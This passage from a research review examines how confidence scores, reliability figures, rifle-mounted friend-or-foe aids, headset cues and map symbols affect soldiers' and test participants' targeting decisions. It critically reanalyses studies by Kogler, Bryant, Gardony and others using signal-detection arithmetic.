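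A different adjustment, exaggerating the calibrated probabilities, did change decisions. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula and setting that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like 79%, and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To cancel out this distortion, they showed roughly 90% when the true figure was 79%. People's decisions then followed the model more closely in both experiments.

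This approach has some support, since Tatasciore and colleagues' students did give too little weight to highly confident advice. But Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people followed the model, not whether they made better decisions. On a targeting display, the adjustment would mean deliberately showing more confidence than the evidence supports. A commander who required 90% certainty before a strike would unknowingly approve targets that were only 79% certain.

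### Confident accusations

People may resist a confident machine when its answer could harm someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI, placed on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. One group knew that the AI was 89% accurate, and another knew that it was 54% accurate.

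With the better AI, participants moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points toward "truth" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truth" verdicts only 3 points toward "lie". They tended to move "lie" verdicts further when the AI was more confident. Their final ratings were also worse than the AI's. If one true and one false account were picked at random, the AI would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, and the participants would do so 76% of the time.

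The title overstates what people got wrong. Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be correct than a less confident one, and people had no reason to give it more weight. A person who moved a verdict from "almost certainly a lie" to "probably a lie" had softened the accusation without rejecting it. Most of the harm came from people overriding a good AI, whatever confidence it displayed, at a task where people do little better than chance.

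The reluctance to accuse may carry over to calling a person or vehicle hostile, which is also an accusation with serious consequences. But Loconte and colleagues link this reluctance to people's usual assumption that others are honest, and soldiers who expect an ambush may assume the opposite. Also, nobody in the experiment suffered for a wrong answer, whether it was a false accusation or a missed lie.

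### When a confidence score can help

A confidence score is most useful when it is low for the mistakes the operator would otherwise accept. Suppose software makes 100 identifications and 20 are wrong. An operator looking only at the pictures catches 12 of the errors and misses 8. The display marks 30 identifications as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong. If the 15 include all 12 errors the operator would have caught anyway, the marks reveal only 3 new ones. If they include the 8 the operator would have missed, the marks reveal all 8. The scores could be equally well calibrated in both cases, so a calibration test wouldn't show the difference.

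Cases where confidence scores are less useful may be common, because people and software often find the same pictures hard. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment were already good at the task, and those in Price's could check each suggestion against a table, so the scores could add little in either experiment.

The operator also needs a way to check the doubtful cases, such as a second sensor or a closer pass. Without one, the operator can only accept or reject all 30 marked identifications, half of which are right. Rejecting all low-confidence advice worked for the pilots only because three-quarters of it was wrong. More time doesn't necessarily help. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment spent almost two seconds longer on "somewhat confident" advice but were not significantly better at telling whether it was right.

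Developers could measure how much operators' errors overlap with the software's before they put confidence scores on a display. Operators would judge a set of test pictures with the software's answers but without its scores. Developers would then count how many of the wrong answers that operators accepted had low scores.

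## Reliability information in simulated friend-or-foe tasks

A combat identification aid mounted on a rifle checks whether a target answers a coded query, whereas a confidence score is based on how the target looks to a sensor. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) describes a version that the US Army was developing. The soldier sends the query by pointing a laser on the weapon at a distant figure. If the figure is a friendly soldier whose helmet has a working transponder, a radio that replies automatically, the shooter gets the answer "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the answer is "unknown".

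A "friend" reply is strong evidence, because an enemy could produce one only with a captured transponder or a forged signal, and encryption makes forgery difficult. An "unknown" result is much weaker evidence, because the aid cannot identify enemies. The person may be an enemy, a civilian with no transponder, an ally without the right kind, or a fellow soldier whose transponder has a flat battery. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, warn that shooters may therefore misread a missing reply, and that the aid is less useful where enemies and civilians are close together.

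How often "unknown" means an enemy depends on who is nearby and how many transponders work. If 100 enemies and 100 friendly soldiers are present, with no civilians, and a quarter of the friends' transponders fail, the aid gives 125 "unknown" replies, 80% of them for enemies. If half fail, 67% are for enemies. Some researchers call this percentage the aid's reliability, although it is the positive predictive value of "unknown" as a sign of an enemy. Kogler cites an estimate that the hardware works nearly 99% of the time, but expects it to work less often in combat, where equipment breaks and some friendly troops have none.

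### More misuse than disuse

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) studied the problem early on, in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*. College students looked at pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They had an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. Even when the aid's reliability was very low, misuse was more common than disuse.

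They may still have been right to rely on the aid. Suppose a student can make out nothing in a picture and the aid is right 75% of the time. The student will make the fewest mistakes by always repeating the aid's answer, even though this means accepting all of its wrong advice (total misuse) and rejecting none of its correct advice (no disuse). Camouflaged soldiers are hard to see, so many of the pictures may have been like this. In the colored-dot experiments, where people had better evidence of their own, they relied too little on a good aid.

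More worryingly, Kogler reports that the students were not especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was. It makes sense to follow a perfectly reliable aid without looking, but one that is right 60% of the time deserves little weight once there is anything to see.

The task also differed from using a rifle-mounted aid. The students were looking for a soldier of any kind, whereas a shooter has usually already found the figure and needs to know whose side it is on.

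### Telling shooters what "unknown" is worth

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked 24 people to shoot enemies and spare friends in a simulated combat scene, with and without an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and half the participants knew how often its "unknown" response meant a hostile target.

Wang and colleagues used response bias (c) to measure whether people relied on the aid. People who treat an "unknown" reply as a warning need less visual evidence before shooting, so they shoot more enemies and more friends, and their c falls, while people who ignore the aid keep the same c as without it. Counting shots after "unknown" replies isn't enough to measure reliance, because some people will have shot after recognizing an enemy uniform.

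The experimenter can also work out what c should be, with the same formula as for accepting advice but with a weight for the worse error. If shooting a friend is L times as bad as letting an enemy go, then after an "unknown" reply:

best c = −ln(odds that the target is an enemy ÷ L) ÷ d′

Here are the best values for an invented shooter with a d′ of 2:

| Share of "unknown" replies that are enemies | Best c if both errors are equally bad | Best c if shooting a friend is four times as bad |
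|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +0.69 |
| 67% | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 80% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.10 | −0.41 |

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report of the Canadian defence project behind these experiments, explains that comparing a person's actual c with the best one shows whether they rely on the aid too much or too little. This is better than counting agreements, but the result depends on L, the number of escaped enemies considered as bad as one dead friend. Suppose the shooter's c is −0.35 when 80% of "unknown" replies are enemies. If both errors are equally bad, the shooter is relying on the aid too little. If shooting a friend is four times as bad, the same c means the shooter is relying on it too much. In an experiment, the points for each outcome determine L. An army would have to choose L itself, and most armies would probably be reluctant to put the number in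 writing.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who had to estimate it from experience. Bryant reports that participants found it hard to estimate reliability this way.

People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief about reliability did not correlate with reliance. Bryant takes this to mean that beliefs about reliability affect reliance only by changing how much people trust the aid.

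The missing correlation between belief and reliance is only weak evidence that people's beliefs about reliability don't matter, especially since telling them the true figure did change their behavior. If belief and trust correlated at 0.5, trust and reliance also correlated at 0.5, and belief affected reliance only through trust, the expected correlation between belief and reliance would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real connection.

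A second experiment tested whether the results depended on differences between the simulated aid and real prototypes, such as how the shooter activates the aid and what form its answer takes. These differences affected people's trust in the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. A designer who surveyed only trust might therefore choose a version that makes no difference to shooting.

### Pie charts and meshes

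A reliability figure from a briefing soon goes out of date if friendly units arrive or their transponders fail. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that could show the current figure along with each reply. They compared a pie chart, in which the filled share of the circle showed reliability, with a random mesh, a patch that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell.

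Each graphic came in two arrangements. The integrated arrangement showed both the target's identity and the reliability of that identification in one graphic, while the separate arrangement showed them in different places. In the first experiment, participants used the displays while engaging targets in a simulated combat scene. In the second, they briefly saw still pictures from the simulation.

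Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays, probably because they couldn't read the identity without also seeing how reliable it was. With a separate display, a shooter can read "unknown" and fire without looking at the reliability.

Participants showed greater sensitivity with the mesh than with the pie chart, though in the second experiment this benefit appeared only at lower levels of reliability.

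It is surprising that a reliability display improves sensitivity, because a percentage that is the same for every "unknown" target should change only how readily people shoot. One possible explanation is that a shooter can take in a faint patch at a glance, whereas a pie chart takes a moment to read, so the patch leaves more time to look at the target. That would also fit the second experiment, because the shooter's own view of the target matters most when the aid is unreliable. Neither experiment measured where people looked in enough detail to test this, so the explanation remains a guess.

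The two findings support different design choices. The case for integration is stronger because it concerns reliance, which the display is supposed to change. But the same small group of researchers ran all the experiments with "unknown" replies and reliability displays, and other groups would need to repeat them.

### Live ammunition

Kogler's experiment came closest to real shooting. Twelve US military police soldiers fired live rounds from M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 meters away. Friendly targets had the Army's standard camouflage and enemy targets had tiger stripes. Each run had ten enemies and five friends, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a bullet hit it. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with the 2% level resembling dusk.

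A switch on the rifle simulated the query, and a headset played "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". The soldiers did runs without the aid, with an aid of "100% reliability" and with one of "60% reliability". They knew before each run which condition they were in.

With the 100% aid, the soldiers shot no friends in 180 chances. With no aid and the darkest goggles, they shot an average of 3.4 of the five friends. The 60% aid reduced friendly fire significantly only when the soldiers wore the darkest goggles. With clear goggles, they could see the camouflage for themselves, and the difference between the two aids was not significant.

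The "60%" is easy to misunderstand. It meant that the aid recognized three of the five friends. It responded "unknown" to the other two friends and all ten enemies, so an "unknown" target was an enemy in ten of twelve cases, or 83%. A "friend" reply was always right. A soldier who took 60% as the chance that an "unknown" target was hostile would have relied on the aid too little, and one who took it as the chance that a "friend" reply was right might have shot at a friend whom the aid had correctly identified.

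Kogler interprets the results from the darkest goggles as misuse of the aid. The soldiers reported relying more on the aid than on their eyes, and when it returned "unknown" for a friend, they tended to shoot. "Misuse" fits only loosely, because the aid never suggests shooting. And a soldier who shot every "unknown" target would have hit two friends per run, fewer than the 3.4 they shot without the aid. Kogler also warns that an unreliable aid could increase friendly fire, but in this experiment the 60% aid never produced significantly more friendly fire than no aid.

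The aid did not appear to make soldiers miss more enemies. They failed to engage about one in ten, regardless of the goggles or the aid. They also fired just as quickly with the aid (3.3 seconds on average) as without it (3.4 seconds), although the query alone took 1.9 seconds. The times are limited evidence, because targets disappeared after three or four seconds and a slower soldier would often have missed the chance to fire. The steady rate of missed enemies is better evidence that the query did no harm.

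Every soldier knew the aid's reliability, so the experiment can't show whether knowing it helped. It does show that people rely more on an imperfect aid when they can see less, which is sensible, and that the aid's failures lead to deaths in those same conditions.

Bryant and Smith's comparison included a rifle-mounted aid in a much simpler setting. Twenty-four staff and student volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game. A box on the rifle showed a blue light when they queried a friend and stayed dark otherwise. With the aid, they shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends. The light worked for every friend and there were no civilians, so no light always meant an enemy. The result therefore shows only that people can use an aid that doesn't fail.

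### Knowing about a flaw without correcting for it

Bryant and Smith's other experiment suggests that telling people about a system's flaws may not be enough. Participants could call up a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. In two of the four blocks, the dots were ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions. Participants knew about the delay only in the second of these blocks.

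The delay made participants shoot significantly more friends, and warning them about it made no difference. They still shot over 90% of the enemies. Everyone did the block without a warning first, so some participants may have noticed the delay before the researchers mentioned it. If so, knowing about it didn't help them in either block.

The difference from Wang and colleagues' result probably comes from what people have to do with the information. A shooter who learns that "unknown" is often wrong can demand more evidence before firing, but one who learns that the dots are ten seconds old has to work out where each friend was heading and how far he has walked since. That may be too much to do with a figure already in the sights. It would be better for the software to correct the positions or show how far each soldier could have moved.

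People may also apply reliability information too widely. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), participants supervised four simulated drones whose recognition software labeled targets as friend or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and performance information was available, participants were less accurate and checked the software's labels more often. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right.

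The lower accuracy may reflect the bad drone's mistakes. The ratings are harder to explain this way, because participants had enough information to distrust one drone and trust the other three. Suspecting all four might be reasonable in real life, where drones of the same model are likely to share a fault. But if operators distrust reliable sources along with unreliable ones, showing a separate reliability figure for each source will help less than designers hope, and operators will do some of their extra checking on sources that don't need it.

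### What the shooter can see

After an "unknown" reply, the shooter must rely on uniforms, weapons and behavior, which can also mislead. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) tested this in the same computer game, without an aid. Thirty people watched figures move through a town, with ten friends and ten enemies in each block of trials. Friends and enemies normally differed in uniform color, rifle, walking direction and whether they paused. In most blocks, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one feature of the other side.

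Participants shot between 15% and 25% of the friends, even in the blocks where every feature was accurate. The misleading features did not reliably change this share, nor did they change sensitivity. Participants shot a smaller share of the enemies when two enemies wore the friendly uniform or carried the friendly rifle than in the final block, where nobody had a misleading feature. The share was not significantly smaller than in the first block without misleading features.

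Bryant and Smith's figures suggest that enemies with misleading features made people less ready to shoot, although Bryant and Smith conclude the opposite. In the formula they print, a positive c means reluctance to shoot, and c was positive in the blocks where participants shot fewer enemies. The simplest explanation is that participants let some of the disguised enemies pass.

This matters for how a display should treat "unknown". When an enemy wears a stolen uniform, the uniform is a reason to hold fire and an "unknown" reply is a reason to shoot. Nobody in these experiments had to weigh such conflicting evidence while knowing how reliable each source was. The best-c formula can be used to calculate how far "unknown" should move a person's cut-off, but only if they can tell friend from enemy by sight as well as they did in testing.

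### How far the results reach

These tasks resemble shooting much more closely than judging dots or choosing drug plans does. Participants had a figure in their sights and only a few seconds to decide, and a mistake meant shooting a friend or sparing an enemy. But many participants were students or laboratory staff, and no lives were at risk.

Kogler's soldiers knew the consequences of shooting a friend from their instructions, but they don't seem to have treated that error as worse than letting an enemy go. In the darkest goggles and without an aid, they shot about 90% of the enemies and 68% of the friends, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.8 and a cut-off, c, of roughly −0.9. Because two-thirds of the targets were enemies, −0.9 is almost exactly the best c for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. If shooting a friend were four times as bad, the best c would be about +0.9.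 The soldiers were firing at foam and aluminum targets, and one of their rules was to shoot every enemy on sight. With real friends downrange, they might have held their fire far more often, with or without the aid.

Expectations can have the opposite effect. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. They reported more hostile soldiers when their briefing mentioned a general threat. Their false alarms rose marginally, but they were no better at recognizing real enemies. A soldier who already expects an attack may take "unknown" as confirmation.

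The Canadian team couldn't find a suitable field exercise for testing its ideas. Organizers were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment. The most promising exercise, in Florida in 2008, had no direct way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who make many of those decisions, were also helping to run the exercise.

The largest gap between these tasks and war may be how common enemies were. They made up half of the figures in Bryant and Smith's 2009 experiment and two-thirds of Kogler's targets. If an aid recognizes 60% of friends, as Kogler's did, the meaning of "unknown" changes quickly with the mix of people:

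| People in the area | "Unknown" replies | Share that are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 enemies, 5 friends | 12 | 83% |
| 10 enemies, 50 friends | 30 | 33% |
| 10 enemies, 50 friends, 40 civilians | 70 | 14% |

In the last case, even perfect transponders would raise the share to only 20%, because civilians never reply. A soldier who learned on the range to shoot at "unknown" would usually be wrong in such a town.

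The same arithmetic limits the pie chart and the mesh. The experimenters could display the right reliability because they had placed every enemy and decided which transponders would fail. A real aid can test its own battery and perhaps count the nearby friendly units that have stopped transmitting, but it can't count the enemies and civilians, so it can't calculate how often "unknown" means hostile. A slice filled to exactly 80% would therefore be falsely precise, while a faint, broken patch of mesh would at least reflect how vague the evidence is. A simpler change that might also help is to display "no reply" instead of "unknown", since the absence of a reply is all the aid has detected.

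## Uncertainty shown in sights and headsets under time pressure

A headset or an electronic sight can draw a box or an arrow over the soldier's view, so the soldier doesn't have to look down at a screen. This makes the marked object easier to find, but it can make the soldier more likely to miss other things.

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) measured both effects for the US Army. Eight military and eight civilian volunteers searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected onto the walls around them. For every tank and half the mines, a simulated helmet display showed an arrow pointing to the target and then a lock-on symbol. Occasionally a nuclear device appeared near a tank or a soldier. The volunteers had orders to report it first, and the researchers made it stand out more than the other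 targets.

The arrows made the search for mines much faster without changing the share found. But the volunteers found the nuclear device 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. Psychologists call this effect attentional tunneling.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Each trial ended once the volunteer reported a target, so an arrow that led quickly to the tank left less time to come across the device. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which could matter. But a gunner who fires at the first marked tank also stops searching, so the danger is real under either explanation.

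Doubt about the cue seems to reduce tunneling. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the marking was only partly reliable. This supports showing operators when the software's confidence is low, although a warning on the display may reduce tunneling less than experience of the cue's mistakes does.

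A marker can be useful even when it is slightly out of place. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), 29 soldiers used a simulated thermal sensor to find the one armed person in a line of people. At the longest range, a marker one degree off saved them 18 seconds compared with no marker, and a marker five degrees off saved 13. But every scene contained exactly one armed person, so the soldiers never saw a marker over a group in which nobody was armed.

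### How hurry removes the check

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard formula for how long it takes to find a target among similar objects:

search time = a + (n × T) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of other objects and T is the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one. The product is halved because, on average, people find the target halfway through. They spend the remaining time, a, confirming the target and responding. With a correct cue there is only one object to inspect, so the search time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment by Warden and collaborators, correct cues cut the time from 10 seconds to 5, with a at about 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29.

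Once a cue removes the need to search, confirming and responding take up more than 90% of the remaining time. If the operator has only three seconds, confirmation is the obvious step to shorten.

In the 2023 experiment, 56 people looked for one object among 48 in a room. For some, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. An arrow pointing to the object and a small map of the room both helped more than a picture of the object did. The most helpful cue was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study of soldiers, whose cue was 85% reliable. An arrow in a headset helped the soldiers more than a handheld display did when the cue was right, and did more harm when the cue marked something that wasn't a target.

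It is partly reasonable for shooters to rely more on the display when they have little time to look. Suppose a display gives a 70% chance that a figure is an enemy, that estimate is accurate, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The best cut-off for answering "enemy" then drops by ln(70 ÷ 30) ÷ d′ standard deviations, where d′ measures how well the shooter can tell enemies from others by sight. A shooter with a good view (a d′ of 2) should lower the cut-off by 0.4 and would answer "enemy" about 73% of the time. A shooter who gets only a glance (a d′ of 0.5) should lower it by 1.7 and would answer "enemy" about 96% of the time.

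A designer might add "70%" to the display to make the operator look again. An operator in a hurry would take it almost as an instruction to treat the person in view as an enemy. The operator would then be relying on the software far too much if it is overconfident, or if killing a friend is worse than letting an enemy go.

### False alarms and misses for a busy gunner

Competing tasks take time away from checking just as a deadline does. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students act as gunners in a simulated armored vehicle while also looking after a ground robot and answering questions over a speaker. Vibrations around the waist and a red dot on a diagram signaled the direction of possible enemies. Each route had ten enemies and ten civilians, and the system gave no signals for civilians.

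Half the students had a system prone to false alarms and half had one prone to misses. Both systems were "60% reliable", because each was right in 12 cases out of 20:

| | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies signaled, of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | 8 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that were correct | 100% | 56% |
| Enemies found, by robot task | 55% to 78% | 50% to 61% |
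| Civilians found, by robot task | 32% to 44% | 41% to 58% |

A gunner who knew only the 60% figure could not tell whether to doubt the alerts or the silences.

Which system worked better depended on how well students thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves good at it did better with the system prone to misses. They found many enemies it hadn't signaled, but with the system prone to false alarms they seem to have ignored alerts that would have led them to every enemy. Those who rated themselves poor at it did better with the system prone to false alarms because they followed its alerts. Twelve students used each system, and they were split again by attention control, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose gunners or set thresholds.

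The students found more enemies when they only had to watch the robot's video than when they had to do more with the robot. As the robot task became harder, those with poor attention control appeared to rely more on the alerts, but the trend was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, even a perfectly reliable cue for enemies led gunners to notice fewer civilians.

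In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) found a clearer difference between the two kinds of error. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland, where software had placed icons above some objects. The software left some tanks unmarked for one group, and marked every tank but also some houses for the other. The software's reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

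Missing icons never made people worse at finding tanks than having no icons, but false icons did, even when there were fairly few of them, and the harm was greatest for distant tanks. Overall, people in the false-icon group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people in the missing-icon group, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Yet both groups trusted their software about equally, so asking soldiers how much they trust a headset might not reveal the problem.

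Monfort and colleagues suggest that false icons made people give up, citing the shorter time people spent on each picture as the icons became less reliable. Another possible explanation is that the false-icon group had fewer tanks to find. At 25% reliability, it had 9 tanks and 27 marked houses, while the other group had 36 tanks. Fewer tanks take less time to click on, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The harm from false icons is probably real, but the factor of four may partly reflect how common tanks were in each group.

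Some sensors under development would let soldiers set the alert threshold. A soldier who is afraid of missing an enemy will tend to lower the threshold, and could miss more enemies as a result. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend either limits on the setting or training for soldiers.

### Soldiers shown a threat estimate

The displays in these experiments marked objects without showing how certain the software was. Gardony and colleagues used virtual reality to test displays that did show certainty, with 36 active-duty US soldiers as participants. In each trial, a soldier in camouflage walked briskly down a street toward the participant, starting 50 or 75 meters away. The participant had to decide whether the approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

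Only the camouflage distinguished friend from enemy. The researchers blended the two sides' patterns, so that each uniform was 51%, 65% or 100% one side's pattern. To encourage quick answers, they showed a running score and gave every trial a small chance of ending early, in which case an enemy would shoot.

Each participant did one block of trials with each of three displays. The first was a plain box around the approaching soldier. The second added a horizontal bar above the box, which filled as the estimated likelihood that the soldier was an enemy rose from 0 to 100%. The third replaced the bar with a row of ten dots and rounded the estimate to the nearest tenth, so 75% filled eight dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less variable as the soldier approached.

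Gardony and colleagues removed four participants for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They also dropped blocks in which eye tracking suggested a participant was drowsy, which removed three more people and left 29.

The bar and the dots had little effect on the overall error rate. Participants were wrong 48% of the time, close to chance, when the patterns were almost evenly mixed, and 27% of the time when the pattern was pure. They made more mistakes with soldiers who started farther away (40%) than with nearer ones (30%).

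The displays may have mattered for one group of targets, distant soldiers in a pure pattern. These are the estimated error rates for all pure-pattern targets:

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | Box alone | 10% | 34% |
| | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 meters | Box alone | 18% | 38% |
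| | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, participants were cautious about answering "enemy", so they were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. For distant targets, the caution disappeared when participants had a bar or dots. Of every 100 distant soldiers they called enemies, 18 were friendly when participants had the box alone, 39 when they had the bar and 33 when they had the dots.

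Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the software when the target is hard to see. Less caution alone should also have led participants to mistake fewer enemies for friends, but their "friendly" answers were wrong about as often as before. Assuming that half the targets were enemies, as the overall rates suggest, the table implies that participants called about 10% of the distant friends enemies with the box alone, 39% with the bar and 29% with the dots. On these figures, the displays made participants more willing to answer "enemy" and worse at telling enemies from friends (d′ would have fallen from about 1.2 to 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots).

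However, the evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the 18% figure runs from 6% to 34%, and the one for the 33% figure runs from 20% to 47%, so the intervals overlap. For the bar, the paper prints an estimate of 39% with an interval of 1% to 22%, which can't be right. The same interval appears for the plain box at 50 meters, so the bar's interval may be a copying error.

Gardony and colleagues also compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display, but did not test whether the error rate for "enemy" answers differed between displays. Finding a clear difference with one display but not with another doesn't establish that the displays differ. Even with the box alone, the interval for the gap between the two kinds of answer at 75 meters barely included zero. The result justifies a larger experiment, but not the conclusion that threat estimates cause friendly fire.

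### Moving samples and rows of dots

Gardony and colleagues had expected both displays to improve decisions, and the dots to work best. They modeled the changing estimate on hypothetical outcome plots, which Hullman and colleagues introduced in 2015. These replace a fixed error bar with a series of short frames, each showing one value drawn at random from the possible values. If the software is fairly sure of 70%, the frames might show 68, 71, 70 and 72. If it is unsure, they might show 45, 90, 60 and 85. The viewer sees the uncertainty as movement and needs no training in statistics. In earlier research, people judged distributions better from these plots than from error bars, which even experts often misread.

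The dots turn a percentage into a count, like the natural frequencies that help people apply Bayes's rule. Many people find "seven out of ten" easier to understand than "70%", especially if they are bad with numbers. But the count is less concrete on a sight than in a medical leaflet. The box contains only one soldier, who is either an enemy or not, so seven filled dots don't stand for seven real soldiers.

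Moving samples also take time to watch. Suppose each frame is drawn independently and typically misses the software's central estimate by 20 percentage points. A viewer who averages four frames will typically be off by 10 points, and one who averages 25 will be off by 4. At ten frames a second, 25 frames take two and a half seconds of steady watching.

Participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average, and in that time they also had to look at the camouflage and the windows. Many probably saw only a few frames, so a high value could have looked like a firm warning. The movement may also have drawn their eyes away from the uniform.

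The estimate was also at its worst when they used it. At a brisk walk, a soldier covers about six meters in 3.3 seconds, so one who started at 75 meters was still nearly 70 meters away. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), the study that this one extended, participants took 15.7 seconds on average. The pressure that Gardony and colleagues added for realism therefore also cut off the later, more accurate part of the estimate. (A programming error delayed the distant targets by about a second, so the researchers did not analyze response times further.)

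It is unknown whether the movement did any harm, because no group saw a still bar or still dots. Gardony and colleagues also don't report how accurate the estimate was when participants answered, so it is impossible to say how far the participants should have followed it. An obvious next step is to test software that averages the samples itself and shows a steady "unclear" until the estimate settles.

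### Where the eye has to go

Newer headset research has mostly studied how to guide the eye. Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, found that a reliable cue improved search in wide outdoor-style scenes, and that two cues together worked better than one, particularly when the target was outside the searcher's view. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025) found that having some kind of cue was important in a complex search and that a "gaze line" worked particularly well. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) deals with ambiguity in augmented reality about which object the user is trying to select, not whether that object is a threat.

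The placement of information can matter even when the information itself is identical. In *The Impact of Information Displays on Decision Making*, Shevlin, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 100 online workers play a game in pairs. The players used satellites, spies and other sources of varying reliability to find four missile launchers on a 25-square grid. Half saw the findings as symbols on the grid, with a zero for no target, a question mark for a possible one and an exclamation mark for a confirmed one. The other half read the same findings as lines of text, such as "Possible target at D4".

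Players shown the symbols located 2.35 launchers on average and took 162 seconds, while those shown the text located 1.48 and took 258 seconds. Random guessing would locate 0.64. The text gave the same three levels of certainty as the symbols and stayed on the screen until the game ended, but players had to read it line by line instead of scanning the grid.

Shevlin and colleagues also report that players with the text were significantly more confident in their answers, despite doing worse. But the test result they print (t = 1.23) gives a p-value of about 0.22, so the difference in confidence could easily be chance. The evidence for the difference in launchers found is much stronger. However, it comes from a game played at a desk, and a soldier with three seconds to decide would have even less time to read a line of text.

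## Map symbols for uncertain identity and position

A map symbol is quicker to read than a line of text, but it has little room to show uncertainty. Armed forces take their symbols from common standards so that a ship's crew can read an army's map. The current American standard is the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), or MIL-STD-2525E. NATO's equivalent is APP-06(E) (2023). The symbol for a track, which is the system's running estimate of one object, is usually a frame around an icon showing the object's type.

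### Seven kinds of frame

The frame's shape and color show the track's standard identity, a term that the Department of Defense adopted in 2008 in place of "affiliation". These are the frames for a unit on land, with meanings from the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014):

| Identity | Frame | Color | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Dotted cloverleaf | Yellow | Nobody has tried to identify the track yet |
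| Unknown | Cloverleaf | Yellow | Evaluated but not identified |
| Friend | Rectangle | Light blue | Belongs to a declared, presumed or recognized friendly group |
| Assumed friend | Dotted rectangle | Light blue | Assumed friendly from its characteristics, behavior or origin |
| Neutral | Square | Green | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Dotted diamond | Red | Potentially hostile |
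| Hostile | Diamond | Red | Characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat |

Five of these form a rough scale, from friend through assumed friend, neutral and suspect to hostile. The definitions set no probability at which "suspect" becomes "hostile", so one navy could switch at 60% and another at 95%. "Neutral" is an odd midpoint, because a crew can be completely certain that an airliner is neutral. "Unknown" and "pending" are not on the scale, because a track with either label could turn out to be anything. A red diamond marks a track as hostile, but under the definition that doesn't necessarily mean anyone may attack it.

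A map can also show a two-character rating of the report behind a symbol. A letter from A to E grades the source from completely reliable to unreliable, and a number from 1 to 5 grades the report from confirmed to improbable. F means the source's reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means the same for the report's truth, so F is not a worse grade than E. B2 means a usually reliable source and a probably true report, again without percentages.

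A broken outline can mean two things. In the 2014 edition, black and white dots mark doubt about identity, while dashes mark a position that is planned, expected or only suspected. A frame can't show both, so for a pending, assumed friend or suspect track the display leaves out the position's status. If an unconfirmed report places a suspect truck in a village, the frame shows doubt about whose truck it is but not about whether it is there.

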